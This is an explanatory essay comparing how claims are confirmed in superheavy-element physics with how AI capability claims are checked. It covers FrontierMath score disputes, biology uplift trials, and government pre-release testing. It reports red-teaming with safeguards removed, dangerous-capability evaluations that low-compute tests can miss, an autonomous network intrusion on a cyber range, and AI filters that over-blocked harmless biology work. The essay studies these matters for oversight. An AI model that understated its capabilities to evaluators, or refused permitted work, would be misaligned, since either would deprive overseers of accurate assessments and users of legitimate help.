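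The JWG made reproduction mandatory for any element produced or identified by a method with little or no track record, preferably in another laboratory and by a different or improved technique. Its examples of such methods include exchanges of many protons and neutrons between two very heavy nuclei, and searches for long-lived elements in nature. Confirmation is "particularly called for" when other teams have already tried to confirm the claim and failed, because it is hard to disprove a doubtful result outright. Amnon Marinov had argued that the failed searches for his element 112 were too insensitive to refute him. Under the new rule, a claimant who made that argument would still need a positive result from a further experiment.

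The JWG also narrowed the cross-bombardment argument that had decided elements 115 and 117. Hofmann and colleagues objected that seeing the same unknown chain with two targets that differ by two protons shows only that the two parents are related. The argument works only when physicists have already identified a nucleus in the lighter element's chain, as they had with copernicium-283.

Americium and berkelium differ by two protons, and the chains that the panel compared contained no reference nucleus. By the JWG's reasoning, the match on which the panel chiefly relied could not establish elements 115 and 117. The JWG reached the same verdict as the panel by adding other evidence, including how yields changed with beam energy and how decay properties varied between odd and even elements. It also compared yields from different types of separator, a method that had helped identify reference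 nuclei among the even-numbered elements.

Claimants must now publish each decay chain, not only averages, with the time the detector recorded each event. They must also publish the figures they used to calculate the probability that a chain was accidental. This could make fabrication easier to detect, since anyone with the original files could check them for each event at its published time.

### The new procedures

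In 2017 the unions agreed on separate procedures for future panels. Each union nominates three of a panel's six members, who must come from six different countries. No member may come from an institution that is making a claim, has an earlier claim in dispute, or is disputing a claim. If a panel has not reached a decision within two years, the unions' presidents decide whether it should continue.

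Earlier panels collected claims until a deadline and then took years to judge the whole batch. The JWG wanted laboratories to submit each claim as soon as a journal had accepted the paper, so that a team with insufficient evidence would find out while it could still improve the experiment.

A panel now has a right to receive additional information from the experimenters and a duty to ask for it where necessary. The JWG added that examining the original raw data may become crucial, and that the laboratory may have to make the data public too. The raw data tapes would have exposed GSI's spurious chain of element 110 in 2001, but a panel needs a reason to ask for them, and there was none in the published papers.

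Two to four referees review a panel's report, overseen by two editors, one from each union. Both unions' presidents must approve the report before a joint announcement. Anyone may then comment for five months before the presidents decide whether to make it final. The JWG would treat silence from the laboratories concerned as agreement.

These steps should prevent one union from announcing a result that the other has not seen. They do less to make the referees independent, because the procedures ban people from claimant institutions as panel members but set no similar condition for referees. The editors could impose one themselves. McKellar thought the changes would help, while Jarlskog doubted they would change anything.

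### The panels' record

The JWG reviewed the rulings since 1991 and called them "extremely reliable". It wrote that other experiments, most of them at independent laboratories, had reproduced every result a panel accepted, either before or after the ruling. In the few cases where confirmation failed, the claimants had withdrawn the result before any panel credited them.

This seems right about whether the elements exist, since no experiment had overturned a positive ruling by 2020. But the number of rulings is small. The JWPs recognised nine elements, from 110 to 118, and a panel that was wrong one time in ten would still get nine in a row right about 39% of the time. The TWG's rulings add less to the record than one would expect from their number, because other experiments had already tested most of those discoveries.

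Five of the JWG's six members also came from laboratories that the panels had credited with elements. Fahlander was the exception and had publicly criticised the most recent rulings, so his agreement with the final report lends it some credibility.

The panels' conclusions were more reliable than their reasoning. One of the four chains behind the 2001 ruling on element 110 was spurious. The JWG itself rejected the energy sums the 2015 panel had used for element 113 and limited the argument the panel had used for elements 115 and 117. In each case the conclusion stood because there was enough other evidence, or enough arrived later.

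A good record of acceptances also does not show how often the panels were too cautious. They rejected Dubna's claim to element 114 in 2003, although Dubna had the atomic number right. In 2011 they rejected a 2006 paper's claim to element 118, then later credited the discovery to that paper. These rejections delayed the discoverers' recognition by several years but did no other obvious harm. It is harder to assess whether the panels credited the right laboratory, because experiments confirming that element 113 exists cannot settle whether RIKEN or Dubna deserved to name it.

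The JWG expected the next claims to concern elements 119 and 120. To make them with a calcium-48 beam, physicists would need targets of einsteinium or fermium. Oak Ridge supplied 22 milligrams of berkelium for element 117, but reactors can produce at most a few tens of micrograms of the required einsteinium isotope and far less of the fermium. Laboratories would therefore need heavier beams, such as titanium, vanadium or chromium, and might see only a few atoms in several months.

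Most of the isotopes they could make should decay into nuclei physicists have already observed, so the one-event rule could apply to the first chain. One of the most likely isotopes of element 119, with mass number 297, should decay through tennessine-293, moscovium-289 and nihonium-285. A panel that accepted a single such chain would be relying on moscovium-289 as a known descendant, so any mistake Dubna had made in identifying it would also affect the panel's decision.

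## Two scores for OpenAI's o3 on the FrontierMath test

Physicists searching for a new element publish their beam, target and energy, so others can see whether a failed search repeated the original experiment. AI developers often publish a score without the equivalent details. In December 2024 OpenAI reported that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics test. Four months later Epoch AI, the research institute that had built the test, measured about 10% on the version of o3 that OpenAI had just released, though both figures may well have been right.

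### The test and its results

FrontierMath consists of hundreds of unpublished problems that mathematicians wrote and vetted for the test. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a typical problem would take a researcher in the relevant field several hours. The model can reason at length and run Python programs before it submits an answer. A computer then compares that answer with the official one.

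OpenAI's bar chart, which the technology news site The Decoder reproduced, showed scores of 25.2% for o3 and 2.0% for the best earlier model. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, said the company could get over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised*. Test-time compute is the computing a model uses while it works on an answer. A developer can increase it by letting the model work for longer, or by running it many times and combining the answers.

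OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, and Epoch published its own result two days later. In *OpenAI's o3*, Crouse (2025) compared Epoch's 10% with OpenAI's 25%. A mathematician at Epoch, commenting on the forum post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, wrote that OpenAI's announcement of o3 the previous December had contained two scores, one of at most 10% and one of at least 25%. Epoch's result was therefore close to the lower of OpenAI's two scores. The mathematician did not know what the higher score meant.

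The gap was even larger for a smaller model, o3-mini. OpenAI (2025) reported in January that o3-mini solved over 32% of the problems on the first attempt when prompted to use Python, and called the figure provisional. Epoch measured 11%. Epoch's published set-up also lets models use Python, so access to Python probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

### Why chance does not explain the gap

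Epoch tested o3 on 290 problems. If a model has a true success rate p on problems of this kind, its score on n of them has a standard error of

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

With p at 10% and n at 290, the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points. Epoch reported a margin of two points for another model that scored 10% on the same problems. A 15-point gap is more than eight times the standard error.

OpenAI's figure also had a larger sampling error, because the company probably used an earlier set of 180 problems. At a true rate of 25%, the standard error on 180 problems is about 3.2 points. Even with both errors included, fewer than one in ten thousand pairs of tests on equally capable models would show a 15-point difference.

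These calculations treat the problems as a random sample from a larger pool. They cannot detect a systematic difference between the sets, such as one having harder problems. They also assume that OpenAI's score came from 180 problems, but no whole number of correct answers out of 180 gives 25.2%, so OpenAI presumably averaged several runs or used a different number of problems.

### What differed between the tests

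| | OpenAI, December 2024 | Epoch AI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Unreleased preview of o3 | Released o3 |
| Computing | "Aggressive" settings, amount not stated | Epoch's standard limit, which it later raised tenfold |
| Software around the model | OpenAI's own | Epoch's own |
| Problems | Probably 180 | 290 |
| Score | 25.2% | About 10% |

Epoch had no part in OpenAI's runs, so it could only suggest explanations. It thought OpenAI might have used more computing power, a different set of problems, or a more powerful scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its attempts). Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the released o3 for speed and practical use.

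Results from a different test are the best evidence that the model and its computing budget mattered. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that sets visual puzzles for AI models, had itself tested both the December preview and, in April, the released model. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the preview solved 76% of one set of puzzles with limited computing and 88% when the testers lifted the limit. The released o3 solved 41% at its low setting and 53% at its medium one. At the medium setting, it failed to return seven of the 100 answers, which ARC Prize counted as wrong, but seven more correct answers would still have left it well short of the preview.

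OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the preview, and that customers could not get as much test-time compute as the preview had used. It also said it had trained the preview on 75% of the puzzle dataset. ARC Prize's scores therefore can't show how much of the difference came from the model, the compute or the training, but they show that the two versions of o3 could differ by more than 15 points when the same organisation tested them.

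ARC Prize could not measure how well the released model would do with more thinking, because the model answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles at the highest setting. Epoch's test may also have held o3 back by limiting how much text a model could process per problem. Epoch raised that limit in November 2025, explaining that models were increasingly reaching it.

The change of problems probably can't explain the whole FrontierMath gap. If the 290 problems included all of the earlier 180, a model that solved a quarter of the 180 would have solved at least 45 of the 290, or 15.5%, even if it failed every added problem. Epoch measured about 10%, or 29 problems. The minimum would be lower if Epoch had removed some of the solved problems from the set.

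### OpenAI's ownership of the problems

OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, and its contract with Epoch barred Epoch from disclosing this without permission. Epoch received permission shortly before the o3 announcement and then thanked OpenAI in a footnote to the fifth update of its paper, but did not explain what access the company had to the problems. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know OpenAI was involved.

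Another forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew wide attention to the arrangement in January 2025. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the statements and solutions of all but 50. Epoch could test any model on the problems and publish the results, but could not share the problems with anyone else without OpenAI's written consent. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that, according to Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch, OpenAI had promised orally not to train on the problems.

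Epoch decided to withhold the solutions to the last 50 problems from OpenAI, so that Epoch could test models on problems whose answers no developer had seen. It also promised to tell contributors about funding and data access before they took part. The economist Paul Romer was not satisfied, because OpenAI would still own the statements of those 50 problems. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, he wanted a test on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen. His demand is reasonable, because a company that has the questions can pay mathematicians to answer them.

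Fifty problems are also too few to detect a modest unfair advantage, though they could expose a model that had memorised most of the answers. If a model's true success rate were 25%, its score on fifty problems would have a standard error of about six points, so anything from 13% to 37% would be unremarkable.

OpenAI said that it had not used the problems to guide the development of o3. Outsiders can't check this, but Epoch's result is some evidence that the company had not simply trained the released model on the answers. OpenAI had the solutions to most of the problems, and o3 still failed about nine in ten. The result is much weaker evidence about the preview, which Epoch did not test.

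### Why the second score settled so little

OpenAI and Epoch had tested different systems that were both called o3. Epoch's 10% did not refute OpenAI's 25%, because a weaker model with less computing power would be expected to score lower. It did not confirm the 25% either, since nobody outside OpenAI had obtained that score. Epoch established roughly how well the o3 that customers could use performed in a standard set-up, which was useful to anyone who had taken the December figure to describe the coming product.

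A real attempt at confirmation would have required OpenAI to give Epoch the preview, or at least its settings and enough computing power to match them. Such an attempt is no longer practical for outsiders, since OpenAI (2025) has withdrawn even the released o3 from ChatGPT and marked it for retirement in its developer interface.

In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the higher of two such scores could matter more. An outside test that uses an ordinary amount of computing could miss a harmful ability that appears only with much more, and the developer would then appear to have independent support for a reassuring result.

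### What testers need to fix in advance

Large gaps between developers' scores and outside ones are not typical. When Epoch AI compared the two on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, most developers' figures were close to its own, and it concluded that systematic exaggeration was rare. GPQA is multiple-choice and its scores depend less on the scaffold, which may be why the figures agreed so well.

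In Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, published in December 2025, the institute nevertheless warned that differences in how testers set up a test and how they reach the model make any two scores hard to compare. For someone else to be able to repeat a result, the first team would have to settle and publish at least the following:

- The exact version of the model, and the service through which testers reach it. Epoch ran one Chinese model, DeepSeek-V3.2, through an outside host for data security, and so many requests failed that it scored a random sample of 100 problems instead of the full set.
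- The computing budget, including the limit on thinking, the number of attempts and the rule for combining them.
- The prompt, tools, scaffold and settings. The Decoder describes how Epoch compared four popular programs for running standard tests and found that they differed in the wording of the prompt and in temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are.
- The machine on which the model works. Anthropic found that a strict memory limit can end a programming task because of a momentary spike, even though the model would otherwise have completed it.
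- The problems, the official answers and the grading program, all with version numbers.
- The treatment of technical failures. When Epoch tested xAI's Grok 4 on FrontierMath's hardest tier in July 2025, errors affected 8 of the 48 problems, and Epoch generally marked such problems wrong. The model scored 2%.
- A commitment to report every problem attempted. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, complain that AI companies announce the mathematical problems their models solve but not the ones they fail, which gives "a numerator without a denominator".

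A test can meet all these conditions and still contain errors, as FrontierMath did.

### FrontierMath in late 2026

In May 2026 Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released a corrected version in June. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that Epoch corrected 123 of the 300 problems in the main set, which was used for both o3 scores, and removed another five. OpenAI and Epoch had relied on the same problems and official answers, so both would have marked a correct solution as a failure where the official answer was wrong. The errors probably lowered both scores, but nobody has shown that they contributed to the gap between them.

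In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved the last unsolved problem in FrontierMath's hardest tier, according to the Chinese news report *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026). AI has now solved every problem in the tier at least once, which is a weaker achievement than solving them all in one run.

Epoch now publishes its prompt, limits, tools and code. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* still discloses that OpenAI funded the test and has exclusive access to part of it. xAI also paid Epoch to evaluate Grok 4 and supplied computing credits, but Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement and kept the right to publish whatever it found.

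Developers' own figures can still be changing on the day they are published. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reported that OpenAI's draft announcement gave Astra 98.6% on ARC Prize's newest test, while the published page gave 99.99%. OpenAI said that such changes were normal. This time ARC Prize's own assessment produced a score close to the published one, 99.9%, although that score depended on a particularly powerful set-up.

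Epoch's newer tests avoid some of FrontierMath's flaws by using questions that nobody has answered. *FrontierMath Erdős* consists of 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, and a model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. There is no answer key for a sponsor to see or for Epoch to get wrong. Every model works without human help in the same published scaffold, on a budget of $300 per problem. Adamczewski and Bloom report that Astra solved two problems (3%) and the other four models solved none. Astra might solve more with a larger budget, but another team with access to the same models could repeat the test and know that they were measuring the same thing.

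## Company tests and an independent trial of AI help in biology

Nobody can directly test whether a model helps untrained people make biological weapons, because that would mean asking them to try and counting how many succeeded. AI developers therefore measure things they hope will predict the answer, mainly what a model knows and what people can write with its help. In 2025 a research group outside the companies gave beginners harmless laboratory work to do, with or without AI, and found no significant difference in how many completed it.

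### What the developers measure

The cheapest method is to give the model a set of questions that human experts have also answered. The biosecurity group SecureBio wrote one called the Virology Capabilities Test, on which experts average 22.1%. By May 2025 even an older Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had beaten that score, and Anthropic considered the test saturated, meaning that the company would learn little from a higher score. Question sets are easy to repeat, but they test the model without the person who would use it.

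In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and then report how worried they are. Staff from the consultancy Deloitte spent three days doing this with Claude Opus 4. They found that the model substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon but still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Specialists can notice problems that no question set covers, though a second team might judge the same conversations differently.

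An uplift trial measures uplift, the improvement in people's performance when they have a model's help, by comparing a group that has the model with a group that has only the internet. Such trials are expensive and uncommon. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI companies and credited only Anthropic with an uplift trial.

### Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4

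Before releasing Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources. A second group also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed, and a third had a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4. Deloitte graded the plans. The average score was 25% in the control group, 42% with Sonnet 4 and 63% with Opus 4, so Anthropic put the uplift from Opus 4 at 2.53 times. All the participants made critical mistakes.

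Anthropic's threat analysis had suggested that uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that five times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was below the lower limit. But the company decided the result was too close to rule out significant help to people with basic technical training, and it released the model with stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes these as measures to make the model harder to misuse and its weights harder to steal. Anthropic later called the decision precautionary.

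This was a sensible reading of such a small trial. Anthropic reported a margin of 13 points for each of the two averages. If that is the standard deviation among about nine people, the 95% range for the uplift is roughly 1.8 to 3.6 times, which includes the 2.8 limit. If the margin is the standard error of the average, the range is much wider.

The trial also could not measure a score more than four times the control group's, because the control group scored 25% and perfect plans would have scored 100%. It could show that a model's help kept scores below 2.8 times the control group's, but no model could have reached the level that Anthropic associated with significant additional risk.

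The other tests of Opus 4 gave mixed results. On 33 questions about biological weapons, it beat the experts on 17, one fewer than its predecessor and far short of Anthropic's threshold of 27. It scored 0.83 on one long virology task, above the 0.80 at which Anthropic would count a model as having the capability, and 0.72 on a second. Anthropic thought the 33 questions were unreliable because people had graded the answers by hand. It still had to decide how much each test should count, and another company could have decided differently.

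A few weeks later, Ho and Berg (2025) questioned the whole approach in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. Anthropic had already acknowledged that trials based on written plans were much weaker than real-world tests, and that it did not know how far a lack of hands-on skill would hold people back.

### OpenAI's assessments

OpenAI had run a larger trial with GPT-4 in January 2024, which Patwardhan and colleagues (2024) described in *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-aided Biological Threat Creation*. They recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university course in biology. The participants answered questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, using either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. On a ten-point accuracy scale, experts with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points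 higher than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 averaged 0.25 points higher than students without it. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The Future of Life Institute's table lists no uplift trial for OpenAI, presumably because this trial involved a model that was already old by July 2025. The trial also cannot support OpenAI's more recent biology ratings. OpenAI reported that in its evaluations GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model with extra training in the life sciences, met the company's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry but not the "Critical" one.

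### The laboratory trial

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest trial so far of whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. Earlier laboratory studies had involved ten people or fewer, or had been short. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

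The five tasks resembled steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence, but they used harmless materials and together produced nothing dangerous. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid, keep human cells alive, assemble DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure an amount of RNA. Nobody taught them how. Participants were randomly assigned to two groups: 76 could use only the internet, and 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models came without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

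AI companies were involved in the trial but did not run it. The money came from Sentinel Bio, the Packard Foundation and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of major AI developers. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and three other companies helped with the design and operations. Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over the design or operations.

The procedure also limited how much a biased researcher could have influenced the results. The team registered the main outcome before the trial started, and an independent statistician assigned people to groups. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group they came from. The team lowered the pass mark for producing the virus after the sessions had ended, because participants had received less material than planned, but did so before anyone saw the results by group.

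The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks: cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |
| A "typical" task, estimated afterwards | – | – | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

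The secondary results lean towards a small benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The difference was clearest for cell culture, where it fell just short of significance (P = 0.059). It became significant when the team counted only people who had attended at least 35 sessions (P = 0.025). However, the team tested four tasks separately without correcting for the number of tests. If AI made no difference, four independent tests would produce at least one significant result about 19% of the time.

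Participants with AI succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked, a larger share of participants with AI reached the step. The estimate for a typical task comes from a statistical model that combines evidence from all five tasks. The model put the probability of some benefit at 86%. The team devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it carries less weight than the registered outcome.

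### Why the trial does not refute the companies

Active Site's trial used a different technique from Anthropic's, as the TWG preferred for confirmation. A grader may give a high score to a plan that nobody could carry out, and a second trial with written plans would probably share this fault. A count of living cells or a measurement of DNA does not depend on how convincingly the participant writes.

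Active Site's trial measured something different from Anthropic's, so its result can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 2.53. Anthropic compared average marks for a plan, while Active Site compared the proportions of participants who finished practical tasks. Anthropic's participants had to work out how to get materials, whereas Active Site supplied a stocked laboratory. Opus 4 was available in both trials, but Active Site's participants could also choose other models, and some hardly used AI at all.

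The laboratory trial was also too small to reliably distinguish the groups, because only nine people finished the core tasks. The team had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, and experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial would have had a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance if AI had tripled the odds.

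We can therefore conclude little from the lack of a significant difference, as with Berkeley's short search for element 112. The interval for the main outcome runs from a large reduction in success to a 2.62-fold increase. It includes the forecasters' prediction that AI would more than double the completion rate.

Anthropic had said only that it could no longer rule out significant help, and the trial does not contradict this because it leaves significant help possible. The trial is stronger evidence against treating a plan's score as a forecast of what a beginner would achieve in the lab. It makes a very large effect from mid-2025 models unlikely, at least for beginners with little training in how to use them. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

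Another trial published that month shows how much the type of task matters. Zhang (2026) reports in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They worked on eight sets of biology problems at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. The models alone often scored higher than the beginners who used them, so the beginners were not making full use of the models' abilities.

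### Bad advice or unskilled hands

One explanation for the difference is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by doing laboratory work and can't easily learn from text. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as their most useful resource, which fits this explanation. The cell culture results fit it less well. The team had expected beginners to struggle with cell culture because it depends on practised technique, but more than half of the internet group succeeded.

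In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models and found another cause. They looked at the DNA task, in which people first choose which pieces to use and how to join them, a decision they can make entirely at a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but many of them had requested several pieces, only some of them right, and had then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 had chosen both the right pieces and the right method.

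Twelve people completed the task, which is 21% of the original 56 but 41% of the 29. Beginners may therefore have been better at bench work, and the models' advice worse, than the first analysis implied. But the 29 may also have been the most able participants, in which case the others would have done less well at the bench even with correct advice. Rodriguez and colleagues present 41% as an upper bound on the success rate.

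The analysts also found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes and coped better with badly written questions, and they expect a new trial to find more uplift. This is plausible, but it is still a prediction, because they tested the models' answers and not how people perform when using the models. The analysts also had ties to this work. They came from SecureBio and the research institute RAND, whose staff had helped with the original trial, and SecureBio also writes biology tests that Anthropic uses.

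Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), also at SecureBio, go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They argue that the simplest forms of biological misuse require only basic laboratory skills, and that biosecurity specialists may therefore rely too heavily on attackers' inexperience. If they are right, a model's advice matters more than the 2025 trial seemed to suggest.

### The decisions of late 2026

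Anthropic's policy now distinguishes CB-1, the ability to help make known chemical or biological weapons, from CB-2, the ability to help make novel ones. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September 2026, Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1 and applied the corresponding safeguards. A trial with beginners bears mainly on CB-1. It could help show whether the safeguards are necessary, but could provide little evidence on whether a model can replace scarce experts in designing novel weapons.

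Anthropic decided that Opus 5.5 had not reached CB-2, partly because it differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos below the threshold. Comparing a new model with an earlier one saves work, but a series of models could cross the threshold in small steps. Anthropic had recognised this danger in 2025, when it declined to treat one set of biology questions as strong evidence that Opus 4 was below a higher threshold. It reasoned that gradual improvement could hide the moment when a model crossed that threshold.

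Anthropic tested whether Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, could help people with relevant expertise. Sixteen participants worked on a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, and sixteen on one about rare-earth elements. According to the passages of the system card that Mowshowitz quotes, 27 of the 32 said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without Mythos would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for the work done with Opus 5.5.

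However, no report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model overestimated how new its ideas were and cited studies that were only superficially relevant. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 was very good at searching the literature and at computational analysis, but poor at judging novelty and which technical details mattered.

The estimates of time saved are weaker evidence than a controlled comparison, because participants and graders had to guess how the work would have gone without the model. The low marks for feasibility don't depend on such guesses and are the best reason to accept Anthropic's decision that the model was below CB-2.

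Mowshowitz accepted the decision, but he expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' recurring failures and is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance." Earlier in the year, he had written in *Claude Opus 4.6*, a piece on that model, that Anthropic's process for such decisions "is breaking down".

His concern is reasonable because the evidence for staying below CB-2 consists largely of things the model does badly. If better software or a more skilful user corrected its judgement of novelty, the same model could become much more useful without any new training. A test on 32 people might not include anyone who had discovered how to do that. A laboratory trial with a control group would be better evidence of what people achieved, but it would also miss this possibility if its participants used the model in ordinary ways.

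### A trial takes longer than a model lasts

Active Site finished its sessions on 22 August 2025 and published the results on 18 February 2026. During the eight-week trial, OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, and the team gave participants access to both. By the month of publication, Anthropic was already reporting tests of Opus 4.6. The analysis of what had gone wrong with the DNA task appeared in November 2026, more than 14 months after the last session.

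New models have since come out faster. Anthropic published system cards for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026, Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and Opus 5.5 three weeks later, and it announced Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. An eight-week laboratory trial started on the day the Opus 5.5 card appeared would still have been running when Anthropic announced Mythos 5.2.

The definition can also change. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) included an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. A team that had designed a trial around the earlier wording might have had to argue about whether its result still applied.

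Because a trial can't keep up, a careful developer has to apply safeguards first and adjust them later, which hinders legitimate users. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of blocked biology requests by about 85% because the model's filters had been stopping too much harmless work. The company continued to block work that could also be used for harm, such as some virology and toxicology.

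Records from old trials can help check new models. Active Site had kept the conversations and notebooks, so Rodriguez and colleagues could identify the mistakes of 2025 and see whether later models made them. Anyone with those records could make the same comparison for each new release far more quickly than they could recruit another 153 beginners. The comparison would show whether the advice had improved, but only another trial could show how much the better advice increased what people achieved.

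## AI tests repeated by government institutes and rival companies

Government institutes are the closest equivalent in AI to a second laboratory. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have their own staff and tests, and developers have let them examine models before release. Both were called AI Safety Institutes until 2025. Rival companies also have the skills to test each other's models, and OpenAI and Anthropic briefly did so in 2025.

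### Government tests before release

In the United States, testing depends on voluntary agreements with individual companies, beginning with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), CAISI added Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and renegotiated the two older agreements. The new agreements cover tests before and after release, and according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, developers may supply models with safeguards reduced or removed. CAISI can therefore run tests that an outsider with a public account can't. British testing was also still voluntary in August 2026.

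Some outside evaluators have had more than twenty working days with a model before its release, some less than a week, and some no access at all. A short test may also have a low budget, and AISI thinks low-budget tests can mislead. In a July 2026 briefing, covered in MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), AISI said that hacking results should always be read alongside the computing budget used to produce them, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive."

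In November 2024, the two institutes published their first joint report, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had gathered their findings before Anthropic released the model on 22 October, but published them four weeks after the release. The report covered biology, hacking, software development and safeguards. Anthropic had also tested the model for risks in biology, cybersecurity and autonomous behaviour. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe their methods in detail, including the prompt for the automatic grader in the American safeguard tests.

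MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) describes "separate but complementary tests", with only American results for biology, although the word "joint" suggests that each institute checked the other's results. Separate tests could expose a gross error by the developer, because a model that is poor at hacking should not excel on two other sets of hacking tasks, but they could not verify any particular score. The institutes' second joint report, on OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, again presented the British software tests with their own method and results.

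A British test from late 2026 allows a closer comparison with a developer's claim. It used a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an AISI range called The Last Ones, which imitates the weakly defended network of a small company. AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and AISI did not plant a way in.

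AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, broke in without human help on every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model used as the control, failed every run. Twelve runs is a small sample, but a model with a 78% success rate would have only about a 5% chance of succeeding in all twelve.

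Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. It also names two weaknesses in the test, a setup error that gave the model a head start and the lack of a security team watching the network. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, its failures suggest that the error did not make the task easy. The missing security team is the bigger limitation, because a real company might notice an intruder within five hours and shut it out.

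Even so, this is good evidence for OpenAI's judgement that Astra had reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, because AISI was a different team using a different method. The network was new and had no planted solution, so Astra's success there is much less likely to be due to memorisation, which OpenAI suspected had inflated its ExploitBench score. However, the confirmation was slow. OpenAI published its results for GPT-6 Astra in September, and AISI did not publish until 1 December.

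The verdict AISI confirmed was alarming. Before Claude Mythos 5.1 was released, the institute apparently had no chance to check Anthropic's reassuring conclusion that the model's hacking ability fell short of the company's upper tier. According to Kelly (2026), *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests.

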